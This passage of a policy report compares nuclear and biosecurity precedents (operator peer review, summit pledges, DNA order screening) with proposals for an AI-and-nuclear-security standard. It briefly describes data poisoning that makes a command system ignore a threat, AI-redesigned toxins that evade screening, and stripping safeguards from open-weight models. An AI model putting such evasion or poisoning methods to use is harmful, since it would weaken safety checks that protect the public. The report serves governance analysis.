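Organisers of private talks can publish results without revealing secrets. Nuclear News reported that the NEA's RegLab, described earlier, let regulators and companies argue over an imaginary plant and then released a report on what they had learned. Organisers of private talks could similarly publish the points participants agreed on, the points they disputed, and the names of organisations willing to do a specific task by a set date.

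The Vienna series has not yet led to promises of that kind. The Forum said in January 2026 that its future work "may focus" on shared threat scenarios, tests that use no classified information, and more exchange between the two communities. The Frontier Model Forum also lists shared threat models, tests and safeguards as aims of its nuclear programme. Neither statement specifies a date or which member company will do the work, so outsiders cannot judge whether the work is late.

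## What happened to earlier joint standards in nuclear and biological security?

The Vienna and Asilomar texts set no deadline and assign nobody to check compliance. Older voluntary standards also started with few means of enforcement, though some acquired them later. This section compares four: peer review among nuclear operators, the guides of a professional institute, the pledges governments made at four summits, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The nuclear arrangements that lasted had permanent staff and gave members a reason to keep taking part. A regulator and an insurer also backed the strongest of them. There is much less evidence that any of the four reduced theft, sabotage or misuse.

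| Precedent | Prompt | Who wrote it | How parties join | Who checks | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' peer review | Reactor accidents in 1979 and 1986 | Nuclear operators | Operators become members | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants | Better performance at US plants, while regulation also tightened |
| World Institute for Nuclear Security | Lack of a professional body for security managers | The institute, with practitioners | People and organisations sign up | Nobody, unless an operator asks for an evaluation | Growing membership, unmeasured effect on security |
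| Nuclear Security Summits | Fear of nuclear terrorism | Groups of governments | A government signs, or later writes to the IAEA | Governments report on themselves, and outside groups keep count | Much material removed, but most joint pledges dormant by 2025 |
| DNA order screening | Purchases of pathogen DNA by post | DNA companies, later governments and ISO | Companies adopt the protocol | Mostly the companies | Most of the market screens, but tests have found large gaps |

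### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended a new industry body. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. According to *INPO status and evaluation program*, its staff rose from 36 to 260 in its first few years, and by December 1981 it had evaluated 50 operating stations. A report on the NRC's website records that every company authorised to run or build a US nuclear power plant had been a member since the start.

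INPO's inspection teams include employees of other plants, who can spot flaws that the plant's own staff have stopped noticing and take good ideas back to their own plants. Utility executives make up INPO's board. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry. The council advises on broad objectives and methods but does not judge plants.

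INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. If the findings were published, plant managers would have good reason to hide problems from the evaluators. But confidentiality means the public has to take the results on trust. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC refuse a request from Critical Mass, a campaign group, for INPO reports on plant incidents. The NRC can see the evaluations, but in 1991 congressional auditors at the GAO found no evidence that the agency was relying on them in place of its own inspections.

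Private criticism is easy to ignore, so INPO needed other kinds of pressure. One was shared reputation, which gave Rees's detailed study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, its title. After Three Mile Island, the utilities realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. If an accident cost the industry $26 billion in cancelled plants and new rules, spread evenly over 26 companies, the careless company would bear $1 billion and the other 25 would bear $25 billion between them. That would give the others a strong incentive to find its mistakes before they caused an accident.

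Insurance added to the pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that plants buy cover from NEIL, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. A bad evaluation can therefore cost a plant money even if nobody outside the industry hears about it. The regulator, the NRC, was a last resort. In one case that Trout takes from Rees, INPO passed damaging information to the NRC to force out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

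Shared liability alone had not led US nuclear operators to police themselves effectively. Since 1975 the law had required all of them to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. Trout notes that they did not set up an effective system until they had lived through Three Mile Island and started paying premiums in advance.

American plants improved greatly over the next four decades. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's representative gives the utilities most of the credit. Trout calls the system an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, but argues that it depended on the NRC's powers and the threat of more regulation. That makes it hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Devanney, a critic, describes INPO as a bloated monopoly controlled by big utilities that have little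 interest in welcoming new competitors. A standards body run by a few large AI developers would face the same suspicion. Because INPO's mission is safety and reliability, its success is only indirect evidence about preventing theft.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), to share lessons and review each other's plants. No single regulator or insurer backs it. Its members included Tokyo Electric, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, and peer review did not lead the company to move the plant's backup generators out of reach of a tsunami. INPO's record in the United States therefore shows what peer review can do with strong public and financial backing that an international body would find hard to reproduce.

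The oil industry has already considered copying INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a US presidential commission called on the industry to transform its safety culture, in a chapter titled *Safety is not proprietary*. It argued that the whole industry's reputation might "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as the Oil & Gas Journal quoted it. But 26 utilities owned all the US power reactors, on only 66 sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, while oil had far more companies and projects. Oil companies also compete directly and guard their techniques. Scientific American's *Safety First* reported that they might need an exemption from antitrust law to inspect each other. In 2011 the industry created a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its lobbying organisation.

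Like the oil companies, AI developers compete for customers, protect trade secrets and worry about antitrust law.

### A professional institute without powers

In 2008, governments and non-governmental organisations, including NTI, launched the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) in Vienna. It was meant to help people who manage nuclear security exchange experience, much as WANO does for plant operators. Its services, listed in WINS's *The Knowledge Centre*, include best-practice guides, peer review guidelines, short courses and professional certification. WINS also offers to assess how mature an operator's security programme is.

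WINS doesn't need governments to approve its guides, so it can respond to a new problem without going through the IAEA's fourteen steps. In April 2026, for example, it held a two-day workshop on the benefits and threats of drones. A similar workshop could produce a guide to using AI at nuclear sites. Operators could then try the guide's advice, report what went wrong and get a corrected version.

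This freedom leaves WINS with less authority. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, calls WINS a bright spot in a generally declining field, with a growing membership and a rich programme of publications and events. But it is unclear how far national regulations require the WINS certificate. In 2014, 35 governments promised that people responsible for nuclear security would be "demonstrably competent", and two years later Canada and Britain led a pledge to promote WINS certification. Holgate finds that demonstrable competence has since disappeared from discussions of nuclear security. Security managers still want the certificate, but a plant may face no consequence if its manager has never earned one.

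WINS also serves people whose employers already answer to a nuclear regulator. An inspector can ask an operator why it ignored well-known good practice, even if the guide describing it is voluntary. A similar guide for AI developers would have less force, because in most countries no official has the job of asking them about nuclear misuse.

### What leaders promised at the summits

In 2009 President Barack Obama called for a summit on nuclear terrorism. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. They tried to avoid the weak commitments that tend to result when everyone has to approve a text.

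At the Nuclear Security Summits, each government could bring a "house gift", a promise about what it would do at home. From 2012, groups of governments could also offer "gift baskets", joint pledges that others were free to sign. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, counted 60 house gifts at the first summit and found that governments had fulfilled more than 90% of them by the second. Each gift basket had between 3 and 35 signatories.

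Governments rejected a standard template for reporting their progress, but more than 90% of participants issued voluntary reports in 2012 and 2014. Outside groups, including the two that published Cann and colleagues' report, tracked what each government had done. The next summit also served as a deadline, because leaders did not want to arrive without having kept their earlier promises.

The summits had considerable physical results. Cann and colleagues report that more than 1,500 kg of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium was recovered or eliminated, and that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 to 24. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. But the summits left out military material, which made up 83% of the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium by one estimate in Kile's *International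 cooperation to enhance nuclear security*.

Governments wrote the leaders' pledges, while companies met separately at Nuclear Industry Summits and independent experts held their own meetings. Holgate, who had led US preparations for the leaders' summits, found in 2025 that the industry's pledges appeared forgotten. A code of conduct for reactor vendors, led by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, had also stopped functioning. That code is a closer precedent than the leaders' pledges for a standard shared by companies and civil society, and its failure is a reason not to rely on a company's signature alone.

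Russia did not attend the 2016 summit. Kile reports that it objected to small groups of states using the summits to write guidelines that much larger international organisations were then expected to follow. Relations with Washington were already deteriorating, so this was probably not Russia's only reason. But the same objection would apply to an AI standard written by a few companies and friendly governments and then presented to the IAEA.

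### Why one IAEA circular grew while others went quiet

To keep pledges open after the summits, governments sent some of them to the IAEA, which circulated them to all its members as information circulars, or INFCIRCs. Unlike INFCIRC/225, these circulars record a group of states' promises, and the IAEA's experts and committees have not written or approved them as guidance.

The most ambitious joint commitment, INFCIRC/869, came from the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit. The 35 governments that first signed it promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations and accept periodic peer reviews. This turned advice into a commitment without renegotiating a treaty. Ernest Moniz, then US energy secretary, called it "the closest thing we have to international standards" for nuclear security. China and India joined in 2016.

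By June 2025, however, Holgate judged most of the eleven circulars from the summits dormant. Only INFCIRC/908, on insider threats, had gained a new country in the previous five years. A dormant pledge may still influence the states that signed it, but some signatories stopped doing what they had pledged. INFCIRC/912, on reducing civilian use of highly enriched uranium, includes a form for reporting progress. A 2022 review on the website Hiroshima for Peace found that only two of the 21 participating countries it surveyed, Australia and Norway, had used the form to report to the IAEA.

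Forty states created a Nuclear Security Contact Group in 2016 to carry on the summits' work. According to a notice from the Prime Minister of Canada, one of its jobs was to assess where governments were falling short of their promises. Holgate describes the group as moribund.

INFCIRC/908 did better. The IAEA's original list of participants, from December 2016, had 27 states and Interpol. The IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024) lists 35 states and Interpol, a gain of about one state a year. To join, a government notifies the US mission in Vienna and sends the IAEA a diplomatic note.

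Holgate doesn't explain why this circular was different, but the way it works suggests some reasons. The United States and Belgium shared responsibility for running it. Belgium had a particular interest in the subject because in 2014 somebody drained the oil from a turbine at its Doel 4 reactor, forcing the reactor to shut down for months. In *Advancing INFCIRC/908* (2021), de Laet and Noonan describe a steering committee of ten states and five focus groups that bring government specialists together with private organisations and universities. Organisers planned a symposium every three years and a workshop for practitioners every two.

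Joining INFCIRC/908 also brought practical help. About 40 people from several countries tried out a training course in 2019, and the focus groups drafted exercises that a plant could use to test its defences against threats from its own staff. When Malaysia joined, it said it wanted to share experiences and apply good practices, according to the INFCIRC/908 International Working Group's *Know Your Insiders* (2021). INFCIRC/912, by comparison, asks a government to publish information about sensitive material, and the benefit to that government is less obvious.

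INFCIRC/908 also requires very little of states. Under its main commitment, a state takes "one or more" actions from a long list that includes background checks and rules against entering certain areas alone. The 2024 revision added a commitment that a state can meet by attending a regional event. Even so, only 15 of the 35 states endorsed the additions at the time. China, India, Pakistan and Russia have not joined.

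There is plenty of evidence that the programme is active, but little that insider crimes have fallen. Christian and McLaughlin (2024) describe its workshops and success stories in *Assessing the Status of Insider Threat Mitigation at Nuclear and Radiological Facilities*, but both worked for a contractor supporting the US agency that helps to run the programme. The programme may also depend heavily on that agency. Holgate reports steep cuts to American spending on nuclear security cooperation, although in March 2026 a US national laboratory published a work plan for 2025–2027, *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group*, by Noonan, Landers and colleagues.

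### Checking who orders dangerous DNA

Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA in the post. In 2002 American scientists showed that they could build working poliovirus from DNA ordered this way. Four years later, a reporter for the Guardian had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address in London. Neither event harmed anyone, but both made it hard for the companies to argue that misuse was only theoretical.

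In 2009 five gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed a common screening protocol. Members compare each ordered gene with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches, an expert decides whether the order is legitimate, and the company may refuse it. The US government issued its own voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 ISO published ISO 20688-2, a standard for DNA manufacturers that includes screening, so customers and auditors can now check a company against it.

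Civil society groups have done more here than in the nuclear cases. NTI helped to create IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that offers companies free screening software. Independent scientists have also tested the system. In 2023, in an exercise cleared with the FBI, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The sales were legal, but the result showed that a supplier with a screening protocol can still miss a careful buyer.

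Coverage is also uneven. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, so a buyer they turn away can go to a company in the other 20%. In 2024 the White House told scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version of this policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. British guidance from 2024 was voluntary.

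NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that AI tools for biology could help people evade DNA screening. A team led by Microsoft scientists showed this in *Science* in October 2025, using AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team had told the software's makers before publishing, and after repairs most of the tools caught nearly all the redesigned toxins likely to work. IBBIS now controls access to the study's sensitive data. A group testing AI models against nuclear scenarios could likewise have a trusted outside body hold details that are too dangerous to publish but that developers need to fix a flaw.

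### Where the comparison with AI fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common objections to the comparison were that software is hard to monitor, AI changes quickly, private companies lead its development and countries do not agree on the risks. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself informative.

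INPO had a small and stable set of companies to watch. An AI equivalent could start with a few large developers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it and pass it on. They have no plant to inspect, need no operating licence and may not need insurance. A peer review of the original developer would also miss changes others made after release.

Trout thinks AI developers share a reputation, so one disaster could damage them all. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum could become an INPO for AI, though it has "a very long way to go". (He works for a company that insures AI, but says it did not fund the paper.) The argument is plausible for a catastrophe but weaker for smaller failures. US utilities mostly had their own territories, so an accident at one brought its neighbours few new customers. If a chatbot helps somebody plan a break-in at a fuel store, its users can switch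 to a rival the same day. Investigators might also never find out which model the burglar used, and then no particular company would face consequences for its carelessness.

The summits' best results came from removing material. After Ukraine sent its highly enriched uranium away, nobody could steal it there. A government cannot remove an AI model this way once thousands of people have copied it. Hatz cites research that found no direct nuclear parallel for releasing a trained model.

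DNA screening lets a company refuse each new order, an advantage that model safeguards often lack. A developer can similarly refuse requests in every conversation with a model it runs on its own servers, but not when others run its open-weight model themselves.

INPO's founders acted only after a disaster, but the DNA companies agreed their protocol without waiting for an attack. This contradicts the common reading of these precedents, that an industry will act only after a disaster. However, the DNA companies had no regulator or insurer like INPO's to bring in the companies that stayed out.

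## Why might governments and companies refuse a joint standard?

A joint standard on AI and nuclear security would need the support of far more parties than DNA screening did, and many of them have sensible reasons to stay out. Governments want to keep control of their own security, and companies fear losing customers to rivals that promise less. Many regulators and campaign groups want to take part but cannot afford to. Money would remove some of these obstacles and law would remove more, but neither would do much to reduce distrust between governments.

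### Why governments guard their independence

Governments find it easier to support a nuclear security standard abroad than at home, where accepting one means accepting that others may judge how well they protect their own plants. After Russia attacked Ukraine's nuclear infrastructure, the head of the IAEA set out seven "pillars" of nuclear safety and security, all based on existing IAEA guidance. Holgate found in 2025 that France, Russia, Britain and the United States supported the pillars for Ukraine but blocked efforts to turn them into general rules, which might later apply to their own plants.

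Some governments have long questioned the IAEA's role in nuclear security, and Holgate reports that they have become more aggressive in trying to weaken its resolutions on the subject. They also blocked agreed conclusions at its 2024 nuclear security conference. Many states also won't publicly describe their own progress. In a 2023 index that Holgate cites, only 24 of the 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had done so in the previous two years.

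The sovereignty objection is much weaker against rules for AI developers. A rule on how long a vault must withstand attack touches a state's secrets, but requiring a company to test its chatbot before release does not reveal where guards are posted. A state could accept a shared test for models and keep full control of its plants. Money would not persuade a state to accept outside judgement of those plants, and no law can force it to if it has not agreed. Only trust would help, and it would have to grow through visits and reviews that the state invites.

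### The case of AI in nuclear command

Governments have already tried to agree on a rule for AI in another nuclear field, the command of nuclear weapons. Leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces through a command, control and communications system. AI could help such a system detect a missile in noisy sensor data, but it could also raise a convincing false alarm. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) adds that developers have little relevant data to train on, and that an attacker could corrupt the data so that the system ignores a particular threat, much as the corrupted pump monitor would.

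On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution led by Mexico, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of these systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect, and to inform other governments about them voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The resolution is not legally binding, and its wording gives states a lot of discretion. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

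The table shows what four nuclear powers had already said, according to the resolution, how they voted, and the reasons Mennesson and Harjani report for their votes. It also includes Pakistan and Russia, whose policies the resolution does not cite.

| State | Earlier statement | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | With China in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Against | The text left out AI's possible benefits |
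| Britain and France | That humans should control all actions critical to such decisions | Against | The same |
| China | The 2024 statement with the United States | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' |
| Russia | None cited | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss it among themselves first |
| Pakistan | None cited | Abstained | The text was too narrow and ignored differences between countries' systems |

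India also abstained. The United Nations lists the other opponents as Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

The United States, Britain and France had endorsed human control at a military AI conference in Seoul in September 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), so their votes against the resolution are poor evidence that they oppose such control. They seem to have objected more to other states writing a rule about their weapons. The United States was blunter about a broader resolution on military AI, which it said risked creating a "global governance regime" for a critical technology. It had voted for a similar text a year earlier, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

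Even states that accept the principle of human control disagree about what it means, as a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute pointed out in IPS's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026). For example, a president with six minutes to respond to a warning might see only a summary written by an AI system. The president would still make the decision, but the software would have largely determined what the president believed. A government could promise human control in good faith and still build this system.

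### How consensus removes text

The General Assembly could pass its resolution over the objections of nuclear-armed states because it decides by majority. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), however, adopt the final documents of their review conferences by consensus, so a determined minority can get almost anything removed.

The draft text at the 2026 conference in New York lost its language on AI during the negotiations. The first draft referred to human control over nuclear weapons. The 13 May version added a mention of the risks from AI at the urging of several states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The next version called for human control "at all times". On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, the president circulated a text without any of this. It contained only a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging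 technologies, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026).

The human-control language had wide support, including from the large Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland and South Korea. Russia called it unnecessary, according to Sethi and Samudra's *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that Russia was the only state to oppose it in the earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra think nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip, but they are guessing at motives. Russia's stated view that nuclear powers should talk first would explain its objection equally well.

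The conference then did not adopt a final document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran, so even the vague phrase on emerging technologies has no agreed status. The parties last agreed on a final document in 2010 and will hold their next review in 2031, so at least 21 years will pass between agreed documents.

Some delegations also complained that the May draft lacked wording from 2022 on civilian nuclear security, covering physical protection, cybersecurity, theft and sabotage, according to the Arms Control Association. If diplomats cannot keep existing wording on these subjects, they are unlikely to agree on detailed wording about chatbots.

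A country that objects under consensus rules does not always get its way. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how most delegations defeated American attempts to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests. They were defending a thirty-year-old treaty with a working network of monitoring stations, whereas the AI language was new and had no institution supporting it. This suggests that a joint standard would do better if its supporters put it into practice in a few willing countries before taking it to a consensus body.

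States could also change the rules and vote, but a vote would not make the losing side comply. The resolution of December 2025 showed that a majority can do little when it includes none of the states that must act. Trust is also missing, especially between the United States and Russia. They used to lead the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism together, and Holgate reports that the group suspended its work because they could no longer do so. In November 2026 both governments again opposed firm rules, this time for autonomous weapons. Their opposition left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

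### What outsiders changed

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned that AI in command and early warning systems could raise the risks. Another 72 countries attended the meeting as signatories or observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Associated Press' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

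Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference influenced even the powers that did not attend. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened compensation for people harmed by French tests. The timing supports her argument a little, but a campaigner has reason to claim credit, and neither step affects how these countries use AI in command systems.

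The evidence of influence is somewhat better on a technical subject. The Arms Control Association had long promoted measures to help countries check that others are not secretly testing nuclear weapons. A version of the idea appeared in the NPT draft of 13 May and in a joint statement by the United States, Britain and France. This account of the Association's success is its own, but the texts do contain the idea. The measures also offered these governments a way to check on their rivals, which they wanted.

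Campaigners had much less chance to affect the compromises at the NPT conference. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 4* (2026) reports that the conference's subsidiary bodies, smaller groups that negotiate parts of the text, were closed to civil society. Campaigners had helped to create the pressure to include language on AI, but they could not answer the objections that led to its removal.

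Governments have some good reasons to limit outsiders' role. Companies have products to sell, campaign groups answer to no electorate, and few people in either are cleared to see classified threat assessments. But governments also depend on those companies' knowledge. The General Assembly's resolution gives AI developers no role, even though private firms lead the development of the technology it concerns.

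Even governments that favour regulating AI may oppose a larger role for the UN. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a text on the non-military uses of AI by only 79 votes to 57, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU has written the most detailed AI rules of any major government, so a general dislike of rules does not explain its objection.

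Outsiders could get a formal role without access to secrets if the rules let them propose text and required a written answer. Only governments can change those rules. Even with such rules, officials would still need some trust in the outsiders before telling them anything useful.

### Fail-safe reviews

NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) proposes fail-safe reviews, which need no international agreement. A government commissions regular, independent reviews of its own nuclear weapons systems to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take account of AI.

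The reviewers would look well beyond the launch decision. NTI argues that a promise to keep a "human in the loop" is insufficient because AI can also affect intelligence analysis, targeting and the assessment of an enemy's intentions. Reviewers could ask, for example, whether the president in the six-minute case has any source of information that does not depend on the same software. NTI thinks they may no longer be able to assume, as earlier reviewers could, that a system will behave largely as its designers intended.

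The Future of Life Institute's framework includes similar national measures. One is to run two algorithms that do the same task but were trained on different data, so an error in one is less likely to appear in the other. The framework came out of nearly three years of unofficial talks among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. The five countries' governments have an official dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but at the time it did not cover AI in nuclear weapons.

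A national review avoids both the consensus rule and the need to show secrets to foreigners. Even a government that voted against the UN resolution could begin one immediately. But other countries could not tell whether the review was thorough, and a rival might assume it was a formality. It would also be hard to call the review independent, because the government chooses who may see the evidence.

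The method would probably work better for civilian plants. Each state is already responsible for the security of its own plants. Its neighbours mainly need to know that someone competent has looked at the problem, so the state could publish the questions and the date without the answers. Money and a willing government would be enough to start.

### What a company could lose

Delays and lost customers could cost a large developer far more than running a shared test. A $5 million test would cost less than 1% of the annual revenue of any developer subject to California's full requirements. But a filter that blocks a hospital physicist's innocent question about radioactive sources may send her to a competitor.

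Suppose companies A and B are each considering a nuclear safeguard that costs $1 million. A company that adopts it alone also loses $3 million in sales to the other. An AI-assisted attack would damage the reputation of both, at an expected cost to each of $6 million if neither adopts the safeguard, $4 million if one does, and $1 million if both do. The table shows the total losses based on these invented figures.

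| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A loses $2m, B loses $2m | A loses $8m, B loses $1m |
| **A does not adopt** | A loses $1m, B loses $8m | A loses $6m, B loses $6m |

A and B each lose less by staying out, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay out and lose $6 million each, although adopting the safeguard together would have cost them only $2 million each. A $3 million fine for staying out would make adoption cheaper in every case. This is why Anthropic can say it will not follow some safety measures alone and still want the whole industry to adopt them.

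Real companies are less predictable than A and B. Google DeepMind tracks nuclear misuse even though several rivals do not, and Amazon changed its model after finding radiological uplift. Staff, customers and a sense of responsibility all influence what companies do. But a lasting standard should not depend on every company continuing to behave well when a rival gains by behaving worse. Law would remove most of this obstacle, at least among companies that the same government can fine.

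Companies also worry about liability. If a company measures uplift, a victim's lawyers could use the results against it, and it can avoid creating that evidence by not testing. California's SB 53 may add to the problem, because a developer that writes a nuclear test into its safety framework risks a penalty if it fails to run the test, a risk that rivals avoid by leaving the test out of theirs. Meta gave legal uncertainty as one reason for refusing to sign the EU's Code.

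A legislature could reverse this incentive by letting a company use the standard as evidence that it took reasonable care. The EU similarly lets signatories rely on the Code to show compliance. The protection would need to expire when the test became outdated, or a company could defend itself in 2030 with a test that had been obsolete since 2027.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models give both kinds of developer a reason to refuse a joint standard. A company that runs its own chatbot may see little point in annoying its customers with filters when an attacker can download another model and remove its safeguards. If a free model kept the expected cost of an attack at $4 million per company even after A and B had both adopted the safeguard, each would lose $5 million in total. Adopting it together would then save each company $1 million, instead of the $4 million it would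 save without the free model.

The developer of an open-weight model could not meet some requirements, because it cannot monitor conversations on other people's computers or turn a filter back on after somebody has removed it. If the standard requires these things, the developer will reasonably see it as an attempt by larger rivals to ban its product. Many universities and small companies, including some that study AI safety, also depend on open-weight models.

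Early testing is useful even if a joint standard doesn't cover every model. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by some months, so a test of a new closed model can also warn nuclear operators what free models will soon be able to do. This makes early testing more valuable. The usual conclusion that a standard is pointless if some models remain outside it is true only of filters, which open-weight models make less valuable.

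A law could require developers to test open-weight models before release, and funding could cover tests that small developers cannot afford. But part of this obstacle will remain whatever anyone does, because models that people have already copied cannot be recalled, and neither measure would reach developers in countries that decline to join.

### Can rivals legally agree on safety?

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on how they will develop or sell their products. US courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the harms and benefits of most others. AI developers would face little legal risk if they agreed to use the same test for nuclear risks and publish their scores. But if they agreed not to release any model that failed, a customer could argue that they had conspired to keep a better product off the market.

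Chatbot subscribers made a similar argument in court on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

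The lawsuit concerns a general slowdown and does not directly involve shared nuclear tests. Anyone can file a claim, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that the companies broke the law. But it gives a cautious company lawyer a good reason to keep engineers out of a meeting with competitors, which alone could delay a standard.

Antitrust law serves a sound purpose in standard-setting. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company and others in the steel industry had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. Large AI developers could similarly abuse a nuclear security standard by writing requirements that only they could meet. A blanket antitrust exemption would make this easier.

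The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts it questioned opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which safety information they may exchange and which subjects, such as prices and launch dates, they should avoid. The head of the Frontier Model Forum has asked Congress for this kind of clarity.

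Companies could also avoid making decisions about releases together. An outside body could write the test with advice from large and small developers, and each company could decide for itself how to act on its result. If a regulator required a delay, companies would be obeying the law and would not need to agree on one. Clear official guidance would resolve most of the antitrust problem, so it is among the easier obstacles to remove.

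### Too few people and too little money

Some governments would accept a standard but could not apply it. Holgate expects the renewed interest in nuclear energy to bring facilities to more countries, some with inexperienced regulators. A regulator licensing its first reactor has to hire inspectors, write rules and check construction before it considers language models.

Few people know enough about both AI and nuclear security to help. NTI observes that AI developers and people on the nuclear side often know little about each other's work, and a specialist in both fields can earn far more at an AI company than at a regulator. A shared unit of twenty people could test models and send its findings to every regulator that asked, so each country would not need its own team. This would probably be cheaper than training two people in each of forty countries. Money would solve much of the staffing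 problem, though governments would still have to trust the unit's results.

The United States has cut its nuclear security funding steeply, and Holgate reported in June 2025 that most other countries were also reducing theirs. Voluntary contributions to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which pays for most of the Agency's nuclear security work, were shrinking and coming from fewer donors. The Global Partnership, an international group that funds work against weapons of mass destruction, had shifted its attention to chemical and biological threats.

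The effects are visible in the IAEA's advisory missions, in which foreign experts review a state's nuclear security at its invitation. The Agency carried out only three in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic. At three a year, it would take almost 16 years to visit each of the 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities once. Adding AI to the reviewers' checklist would help little when missions are so rare. This obstacle is about money, and the sums are small by the standards of either the AI or the nuclear industry.

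Holgate warns that executive orders have attacked the independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and told it to rewrite all its rules, including those on security, to lower "barriers" to nuclear energy. An agency told to lower barriers will find it hard to justify a new one. The rewrite could still be a rare chance to add provisions on AI and remove requirements that cost more than they are worth, as its supporters might argue. Other regulators have long looked to the Commission for expertise, so weakening it would make a joint standard harder to spread. Extra money would not restore its independence, which depends on law and on presidents who respect it.

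Taking part is expensive for civil society too. The 2026 NPT conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May. At $300 a night, 25 nights in a hotel would cost one person $7,500, before flights, meals and salary. Only 130 of the treaty's 191 parties took part, so it may have been too expensive even for some governments. A small research centre that also wanted to follow the IAEA's guidance committee and a technical standards body would need most of one full-time employee's time for years.

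A travel fund would help, especially if no single company or government controlled it. Foundations already pay for some of this work, but their priorities can change, and groups that depend on AI companies for money would have trouble criticising those companies. Paying for travel would also achieve little if the important meetings remained closed. Reaching Critical Will used its newsletter to help outsiders follow the conference and to ask for donations, but it could not report on the closed sessions.

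## What could a workable joint standard contain, and how could it be adopted?

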